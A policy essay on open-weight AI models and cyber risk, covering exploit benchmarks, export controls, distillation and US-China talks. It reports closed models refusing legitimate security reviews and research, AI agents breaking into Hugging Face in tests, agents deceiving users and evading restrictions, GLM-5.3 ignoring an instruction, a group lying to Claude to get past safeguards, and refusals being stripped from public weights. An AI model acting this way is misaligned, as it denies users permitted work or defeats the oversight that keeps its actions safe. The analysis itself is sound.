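GLM-5.3 is one of those models. Anthropic reported in September that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic sells competing closed models and wants tighter regulation, so its alarm about an open rival deserves some caution. But CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and put the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August is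 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings put GLM-5.3 closer to Mythos Preview than Epoch AI's index did, so Lambert's claim that it had caught up is more plausible.

### Have attackers used open-weight models?

Attackers certainly use AI agents, but the public evidence rarely shows whether they are running private copies of open-weight models. Sakana AI, in the November announcement of its security group, cites an FBI account of intrusions in which attackers sent AI agents against many targets at once. They exploited ordinary flaws:

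- missing permission checks, like the one on the invoice page
- programming interfaces that don't ask for a login
- injection, where an attacker slips commands into a field meant for data
- server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to fetch something on his behalf

Sakana doesn't say which models the attackers used. Nothing on this list requires a model as strong as Mythos, so an open-weight model from last year or an ordinary closed model could have done much of the work.

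CrowdStrike's October finding is more specific because it identifies the model that hackers misused, a DeepSeek model with public weights. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, so we can't tell from the model's name whether the hackers used a private copy or an account that DeepSeek could have closed.

The best-documented case of deliberate misuse involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop the group from starting, but because the company controlled access to the model, it could detect the activity, end the campaign by banning the accounts, warn the victims and explain publicly what had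 happened.

This also biases the evidence of misuse. Anthropic can report attacks made through Claude because it sees them, but nobody can do the same for a private copy of GLM-5.3. If every criminal switched from Claude to a private copy, developers' threat reports would show a fall in misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A security firm can sometimes identify the model from tools or records that attackers leave behind, but the victim usually sees only network traffic, which may look much the same whichever model produced it.

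The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are safe, and no evidence that they are already causing great harm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but his company had a commercial interest in that view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench task. That was a fair point about K3, but Anthropic's later results for GLM-5.3 make the broader argument much weaker.

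Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent every AI attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running closed models in OpenAI's own tests. By contrast, The Straits Times says there was no evidence that any Chinese-powered agent had escaped its operators' control, although by September Reuters had found at least 20 studies of such agents deceiving users, hiding failures or trying to get around restrictions.

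### What defenders gain

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during that same break-in, The Next Web reports. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because, he says, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In Project Glasswing, repairs fell far behind discoveries, which supports Papadatos's view.

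Open-weight models can also do defensive work that closed models refuse. The developers of OpenWorker, an open-source harness for AI agents, wanted to check their own code for security problems. According to *open models open harnesses open security*, Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol refused, though Codex first mapped out possible lines of attack quite well. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, running them in OpenWorker.

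The essay goes a little too far in arguing that refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has no security benefit. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files and claim to be one of its developers, and the model couldn't tell the difference. The team could also have applied to OpenAI's Daybreak scheme, whose Blue tier is meant for code review, though applying is a burden for a small project. The stronger argument against refusing is that attackers can also use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and K3. Once open-weight models can do a task, a closed model that refuses it mainly inconveniences honest users. Refusals by closed models still protect people when no open-weight model can do the task.

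Similarly, SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, even though the work was legitimate research.

Privacy is probably the most common reason for a company to run its own model. A bank may not want to send its source code to Anthropic or Z.ai, and with GLM-5.2 on its own server it doesn't have to. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* recommends the model for code review, internal security analysis and sorting reported flaws by urgency, all under human supervision. No supplier can cut off the bank's access, as happened to Fable's customers in June, or quietly change the model. If the bank repeats a test next year, it can therefore be sure that any difference comes from its code.

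GLM-5.3 is also cheap to use through a host. Z.ai launched it at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Mythos 5.2. Public weights help independent researchers too. AISI has a Model Transparency team whose work partly depends on them, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without asking Z.ai for access. Even Anthropic's critical report on GLM-5.3 relied on public weights to alter the model and see how well its refusals held, which outsiders can't do in the same way with Claude.

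But a defender who runs a private copy has to monitor it without a supplier's help. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular advises operators to monitor what such a model does and how it reasons, and to check how well it follows restrictions before giving it wider access. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against a related danger, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or document that the model reads. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones.

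### Can developers make open release safer?

A developer can leave offensive material out of the training data, as Tencent has roughly done with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail on Reflection's approach. The company excluded exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of how attackers operate, and also trained its Beam model to refuse offensive requests.

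The best results for filtering training data come from biology. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere showed in 2025 that small models trained without certain dangerous biological texts still lacked that knowledge after considerable retraining on such texts. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering is likely to work less well for cyber skills because they depend heavily on programming and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, including practice at finding flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says its ability to build exploits increased more than the company had intended. The model improved by trying things and receiving rewards, so withholding books about exploits might not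 have made much difference.

Z.ai started from weights that anyone can download. Another organisation could give GLM-5.2 similar training if it had skilled staff, a lot of computing power and many practice environments. That would probably be too difficult for a criminal gang but might not be for a state agency, so filtering is more useful against amateurs than against governments.

Tamper-resistant training is more ambitious. It aims to make a model resist attempts to remove its refusals or teach it dangerous skills. In 2024 a group led by researchers at Princeton found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat two early methods that had looked promising, and warned that tests of such safeguards can easily make them look more durable than they are. No public test appears to show tamper-resistant training safeguarding the cyber skills of a model as strong as GLM-5.3, so for now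 it would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to publish a model.

Z.ai tried a staged release of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access under a tiered scheme. The delay gave outsiders notice that a strong model was coming, and gave Z.ai a last chance to decide against publishing the weights.

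The two weeks of hosted-only access did little for the safeguards, judging by the later results. The version Z.ai published refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and the refusals it did have were easy to remove. Two weeks is also very little time to repair software. A longer period of hosted-only access would help defenders more, and Z.ai could charge for it. But the extra time helps only if organisations use it to repair their systems, and a delay can't restore control after the weights are published.

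*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how open to make each model after rigorously assessing its risks. A developer might publish a weak model's weights freely, keep a stronger one on its own servers and give only vetted users access to the most capable one. This is sensible because publishing is the last decision the developer fully controls, but it depends on tests that are done before release and measure the right thing.

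The public tests of GLM-5.2 came after its release, so they could inform users but not the decision to publish. CAISI also left the trained refusals in place, though a serious attacker would remove them. A better test would include an altered version of the model, as Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit allows, and use a harness built for security work. Reflection tested Beam on hacking puzzles in its general harness, which it hadn't tuned for security at the time, so an attacker with better tools might get better results from the model than the company did.

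Tests can also exaggerate a model's skills. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. Remembering the original version of a program makes it much easier to spot what someone has changed, but the model can't do this with private code it has never seen. A developer therefore needs test programs that were never public. It also needs a safety margin for improvements that other people may make after release.

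Governments could also require hosts to screen requests, keep records and close the accounts of customers who attack others. Screening tools are becoming cheaper. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and says it performs as well as models seven times its size. Mistral's own claim is about content in general, not cyber requests, where a host has to distinguish security testers from attackers.

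To tell them apart, a host would need to know its customers about as well as Daybreak does, which would cost money and drive some customers away. There appear to be no public figures on how much cyber misuse hosts catch now. Duties on hosts would probably stop some people who can't afford a server or don't know how to set one up, but skilled attackers could rent a bare machine or find a host in a country without such rules. As smaller models improve, more people will be able to do without a host.

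## What has Washington done about Chinese open-weight models?

The US government has restricted the chips that Chinese companies need to build their next models, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips they rent abroad. It has done very little about the models Chinese companies have already published. American companies may still download, host and use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and officials have so far only discussed requiring them to disclose this publicly.

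### Why Washington can't recall a published model

American export law controls goods, software and technology that leave the United States, and some foreign products that contain American technology. A company in Chicago that downloads GLM-5.2 is importing a Chinese file, so export licensing doesn't apply. Washington also can't order Z.ai to take the file down, and copies would remain even if Z.ai removed it.

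The Export Administration Regulations also generally don't cover published technology or software, which anyone can freely get and pass on. Posting on a public website counts as publishing, so even an American developer doesn't normally need a licence to release a model's weights publicly.

The Biden administration accepted this when it wrote the first export control on weights in January 2025. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created category 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models with public weights and so left most open-source development alone. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, removing the only American export category written for model weights. China had proposed creating one a month earlier.

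Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints, where a developer or user still needs something Washington can withhold.

| Point of control | In force | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No sales of the best chips to China; licences for some weaker ones | Chip tracking and stricter licence reviews |
| Rented computing | The November rule | The Remote Access Security Act |
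| Access to American models | Mainly the developers' own checks and bans | Sanctions on companies that distill American models |
| Hosting in the United States | No general restriction | Legal liability for companies that host Chinese models |
| Government purchasing | Bans in some states and agencies, mostly on DeepSeek | A ban across the federal government |
| Use by private companies | No general restriction | Public disclosure |

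The measures in force mostly affect how fast Chinese companies can build new models. Those that would affect existing models are still mostly proposals.

### Chips for China

The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the second-tier H200, and they need a licence for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed this on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under licence conditions that the government published in the Federal Register in January, a supplier may ship to China and Macau at most half the quantity of a product that it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers so that forbidden users can't reach the chips remotely.

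A Chinese company can't avoid these controls by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. Commerce confirmed this in guidance on 31 May, which CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

The Entity List imposes further limits on named companies, but it has had no visible effect on their publication of models. Z.ai had been on the list for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American goods but does not forbid Americans from downloading the weights it releases.

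Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive open-weight models. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall with more efficient algorithms and model designs. Their models might have been better or come out sooner with unlimited chips, so the releases don't prove that the controls failed. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

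### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have rented time on chips they can't buy, on a large scale, from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American investigators suspect that some of those chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, the Commerce Department released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors".

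Since 19 November, anyone who knows that advanced American chips are going to a foreign data centre has needed a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology".

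Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Around 760 H100s reach the limit, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's figure is about 330 chips because it counts a newer Nvidia model that is more than twice as fast.

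This is a lot of computing power for running a model but not much for training one. GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a data centre could run more than 90 copies for Chinese customers without a licence. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take roughly two years to train such a model. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that time, but a year is still too long when models are out of date within months.

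The rule also tries to prevent obvious workarounds. If a Malaysian company wanted to buy 1,000 H200s and rent them all to an AI laboratory in Beijing, its supplier would need a licence, because the chips have a combined TPP of about 16 million. Splitting the chips between two buildings that share work wouldn't avoid this, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The supplier would also need a licence if the company rented the chips to a Singapore firm that trains models for the laboratory. If the Malaysian company first rented the chips to local banks and gave them to the laboratory a year later, it would need a licence then, because the rule treats a forbidden change of use as a new transfer.

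A second requirement applies to this buyer, whoever its customers are. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Commerce considers chips sent there more likely to reach forbidden users than chips sent to most other countries. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for approved organisations.

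Data centres that already rent a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese AI companies had tried to lock in overseas capacity before the rule came out. Unless Commerce grants many licences, most of those contracts will provide only three months of computing above the limit.

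A Chinese company could still rent by staying under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for one large training run but fine for serving customers or running many small experiments. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content. This exemption excludes anything that generates text or software, so it doesn't permit training a language model.

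Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers must collect records of a data centre's customer checks, including checks for indirect control by Chinese owners. If the data centre won't provide them, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. This gives suppliers a good reason to ask, but a shell company with convincing documents could still pass the checks.

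The rule may also face a court challenge. Like the June order against Anthropic's models, it conflicts with Commerce's earlier advice on remote use, and the Remote Access Security Act, which Commerce supported, has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether Commerce has the authority for every part of the rule. But the rule has a firmer basis than the June order. A chip that goes from California to Malaysia has certainly been exported, and Commerce has long attached conditions to what buyers do with exported goods. The weaker part is the claim that a data centre "transfers" a chip when it merely takes on a different customer.

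Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun immediately accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the rule broke understandings between the two countries, VOA reports.

The administration was divided too. The announcement, unusually, said that Commerce's rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and that the decision was Commerce's. Senators are considering chip tracking, changes to licence reviews and closer alignment with allies' controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

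### Distillation and the accusations of theft

Washington's other main complaint is that Chinese companies distill American models, which means training their own models on large numbers of the American models' answers. If they ask for reviews of web-shop code, for instance, the new model is trained on thousands of examples of how a stronger one looks for a missing permission check. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the American companies' terms of use forbid.

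In April, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then began raising the issue with other governments. In July, Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. He also warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". By November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over the alleged theft.

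Anthropic had published the most detailed public accusation in February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, most of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. In response, it built classifiers to detect such patterns of requests, tightened its checks on new accounts, and began sharing what it learned with other developers and cloud companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

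Only Anthropic can see its own logs, and it competes with the companies it accused. The FBI has since accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology as well. An FBI accusation carries more weight than a competitor's, but it isn't a court's finding. The Chinese Embassy told Reuters for the November report that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology, which "will only stifle global AI advances". The embassy was responding to American policy in general and didn't say whether the companies did what Anthropic describes.

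"Theft" may also be hard to establish in law. Opening accounts under false names breaks a contract and may be fraud. But American copyright generally requires a human author, so it is unclear whether Anthropic owns Claude's answers the way a publisher owns a book.

Nobody appears to have measured how much distillation has shortened the lag. AISI estimates that the lag on cyber tasks narrowed by only two or three months between 2025 and July 2026, mostly on short tasks. Distillation should help most on these tasks, because a closed model will readily explain code and solve programming problems, so it could plausibly account for much of the narrowing there.

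Copying American models' answers is a poor explanation for Chinese models' progress in writing exploits. The American models' refusals leave few good answers to copy, and GLM-5.3's gains came after Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to find flaws. More efficient training and better harnesses must also account for some of the narrowing of the gap between Chinese and American models.

If American companies stopped distillation completely, the lag might return to its 2025 length, or grow longer if distillation was already shortening it then. A few extra months would help people repairing software, but wouldn't affect models that are already public. A student model already trained on Claude's outputs would also keep working without access to Claude.

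### Hosting, buying and using Chinese models

Congress and the courts have much more power over the American companies that distribute Chinese models, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. Lawfare describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

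A hosting ban would mainly affect honest users. Criminals could still download the files from ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, as easily as from Hugging Face. A law-abiding bank would lose the option of running GLM-5.2 through an American cloud company, which is safer than sending its code to Z.ai. Screening duties for hosts would do more to curb hacking, and Congress could apply them to every model with strong cyber skills, including American ones.

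Sanctions would have a similar limit. They could stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's hosted service or investing in the company. It is less clear whether they could stop someone from downloading the free model weights, because the main sanctions statute protects the exchange of informational materials.

Washington has even less influence outside the United States. In June, according to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

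Governments can decide what they buy. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The US Navy also told its staff not to use it. These bans were mostly about DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China. That concern applies less to a private copy of the weights, which sends nothing. In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies generally. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, so a general ban was either not in force or not being enforced.

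Private companies face political pressure over their use of Chinese models, but no legal duty. The Hindustan Times reports that the Treasury and Kratsios's office have discussed making companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. The plan would suit an administration that wants to discourage Chinese models but dislikes regulation and doesn't want a fight with Beijing or American industry.

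The plan could apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb says it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers that keep its data separate. A notice on its website would be better if it said who runs the model and where the data goes, rather than just "we use a Chinese model", because those details matter most to a customer's privacy.

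Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea and argued that risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines. He has a point, because a model could write insecure code or follow hidden instructions wherever it runs. But the company can find these faults only by testing the model, and it should test American models for them too.

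Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI earlier in the year. They wrote to Airbnb, to DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and to Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. The joint report of 20 November found Chinese models in wide use, which shows how much of the economy a ban would disrupt. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese.

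All of these measures are better suited to reducing dependence on China than to reducing cyberattacks, because a ransomware gang could still use Kimi even if every American company stopped using it.

### The American open-weight alternative

An easier way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to offer companies American open models. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and Reflection AI has Beam. The administration promised to encourage such models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it has not done so consistently. In August 2026, the White House published a technology strategy that names 15 critical areas and lists 12 subfields of AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, and a separate AI plan is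 still due.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objects to open weights partly because he thinks free models will take away the revenue that pays for the next generation of closed ones. He also sees China's releases partly as its usual strategy of aggressive exports. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if the best closed models are as valuable as he says, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch, the closed models weren't worth the extra price. This reply answers the objection for ordinary office work but is less convincing for security research, where the strongest model also benefits people who never pay for it, such as the users of a browser that Mythos helped to repair.

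The administration has apparently been more lenient with American open-weight models than with closed ones. The open-weight models are reportedly exempt from its new guidelines for reviewing frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The review is voluntary, and in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework, so outsiders can't check the exact terms.

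Supporters of the exemption can argue that American open models are too weak for it to matter, since all of them trail GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so delaying a weaker American model for a month wouldn't keep anything from them, and it would give American companies one more reason to pick a Chinese model. Small developers may also find it hard to deal with several agencies before each release. Just Security makes a related case against export controls on American open models, arguing that checking every user's identity would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home.

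The argument against is that review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable. If Meta published a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos, officials who tested it the following week would learn of the danger only after the model was public. Developers could also avoid review by publishing a model's weights, which is the wrong incentive.

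This second argument is a better basis for a lasting rule. Whether a model needs review should depend on what it can do compared with what is already public. By that standard, Muse Glimmer could probably skip review today, but an American model clearly better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits would need it.

### What the talks with Beijing produced

Chinese companies can't recall their published models either, but Beijing can influence what they publish next, so an agreement with China could in principle limit future releases in a way that American law can't. President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but neither meeting appears to have produced an agreement on open weights or on AI in cyberattacks.

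After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*) write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

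The channel could still be useful if it works. If an AI agent from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a quick message from Washington could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a US government attack. The channel would be harder to use if a criminal attacked with a private copy of a Chinese model, because Beijing might know no more about the attacker than Washington did.

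Bessent gave a fuller list of aims on 10 November, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would matter for open weights because Z.ai's and Moonshot's own tests before release are the last chance to catch a dangerous model. There is no public sign so far that it has begun.

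After meeting for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said, the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The Chinese account is vaguer and isn't specifically about the military. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that understanding to other major operations. It would not cover a criminal's use of an AI model, and an ordinary intrusion by a spy agency probably wouldn't count as a major military operation.

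Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi, by contrast, has been promoting open-source AI abroad and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi left Shenzhen without settling their dispute over chip controls, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

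## Does it make states safer when rivals each have such models?

Rival states can be safer when each has a model like Mythos, mainly because they can use it to repair software. The threat of retaliation may help prevent the largest attacks, but it does little against the spying and theft that make up most state hacking. Their safety also depends heavily on how fast people install repairs and who else gets the models.

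### Zhou's argument

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, made the best-known case for rivals each having such models in a June speech presenting his company's two security tools (Sina, *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文*, 2026). He called Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era because it can find flaws and build attacks from them by itself. He argued that if only one state has such a model, that state can collect flaws in its rival's systems without the rival knowing which or how many it has found. He warned that China faced this "one-way transparency".

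He then said that the Cold War never turned nuclear because "both sides had nuclear weapons and deterred each other", in The Decoder's translation. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity, and concluded that China needs its own Mythos.

Zhou belongs to China's top political advisory body, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, but he was speaking as a company founder with a product to sell, so his argument isn't a statement of Chinese policy. *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (Cirenza, 2016) quotes similar remarks from 2013 by the chief of staff of the Chinese army and by John Kerry, who was about to become US Secretary of State, so the comparison is neither new nor especially Chinese.

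### Are software flaws like nuclear weapons?

Unlike a nuclear warhead, which still works if the enemy knows about it, a software flaw cannot be used against a target that has patched it. The attacker may not find out about the patch until the attack fails.

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), one of the main academic treatments of the subject, Joseph Nye argued that attackers can't be certain when a cyberattack will take effect, how long it will last or how far it will spread. His examples were far less destructive than a nuclear strike. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 225,000 customers for three to six hours. Stuxnet, a virus widely thought to be American and Israeli, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

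AI could make attacks much larger. Zhou said in an October interview (NetEase, *周鸿祎谈AI*, 2026) that first-rate human hackers are rare, while someone with a fairly good AI hacker can copy it a thousand times. That is a good reason to expect more attacks, but a state that relies on retaliation also needs to know that its weapon will work when needed.

Zhou's best answer is that the ability to keep finding flaws is an advantage that outlasts any single flaw. If a rival repairs one, the model can look for another, and he says finding a valuable flaw with Mythos may cost less than $1,000 in computing. But a state that wants to retaliate on a particular day needs a working exploit for a particular target, and replacing one that has just failed could take too long.

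Repairs can also push a country to attack early, a danger that Zhou's comparison leaves out. In a crisis, a country with missiles on submarines can wait because the missiles will still work next month, but a country with a secret way into its rival's power grid may lose that access at the next software update. The pressure to attack grows as both sides find and fix flaws faster.

### Can the United States see China's flaws?

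Zhou is right that searching for flaws can be invisible. If American analysts run Mythos on their own copy of a Chinese program, nobody in China will notice. But they can only do this with software they can obtain. The web shop in the earlier example runs its code on its own server, so an outsider has to test it by sending requests, which the shop can record. The control systems of a Chinese power company are even harder to examine from abroad.

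China was also probably never as blind as Zhou suggests. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign whose operators had no access to Mythos but still picked out individuals, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from masses of stolen data.

By October, Zhou was also claiming that Tulongfeng had found more than 10,000 flaws in three months. Some had been in Windows and Office for seven or eight years, and others were in Codex and Claude Code, the American programming tools. Outsiders can't verify the total, but if it is even roughly right, China can find many flaws in American software too. GLM-5.3 has also come close to Mythos Preview on one exploit test. The Americans probably still have an advantage because their newest models are better, but they lead by only some months.

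### Does mutual possession deter attacks?

Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that an action will do them more harm than good. If the harm is retaliation, the attacker has to believe that the victim can identify them and hit back.

Secrecy helps an attacker but weakens deterrence. In *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age*, Geist (2015) recalls that Senator Angus King cited the film *Dr. Strangelove* in a discussion of cyber weapons: a doomsday machine deters nobody unless its owner tells people about it. Zhou stresses that a rival can't know which flaws a state has found. If the state reveals one to prove its strength, the rival can repair it.

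A state could instead announce how many flaws it has found, as 360 did, though its rival may not believe the number. Or it could publish hashes of the flaws, as Anthropic does, and reveal the details after the flaws are fixed. This would show that the state could find serious flaws some months ago, but not that it can get into its rival's power grid today.

Victims also have to work out who attacked them, which specialists call attribution. Nye quotes an American defence official as saying that a missile "comes with a return address", while a computer virus generally doesn't. Investigators first blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American living in Moscow and Tel Aviv.

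Nye thought governments could often identify attackers well enough to deter them, by combining technical evidence with human intelligence. Attackers can't be sure how good the other side's investigators are. Zhou says 360 has caught about 60 hacking groups backed by foreign states. If he is right, the company's skill at tracing intruders may do more to deter attacks than Tulongfeng does. But an investigation can take months, while an automated attack may be over in hours. Open weights also remove a possible clue, because if an American hospital were attacked with Kimi K3, the attacker could be anyone in the world.

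The strongest evidence against Zhou's comparison is that states hack each other all the time. In 2017 Nye reported that the Pentagon alone counted more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argue that threats of retaliation don't suit a domain where rivals are in constant contact. Harknett explains in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that people judge deterrence by the absence of action, but in cyberspace action never stops. He and Fischerkeller want the United States to run continuous operations against its rivals instead, a strategy they call persistent engagement.

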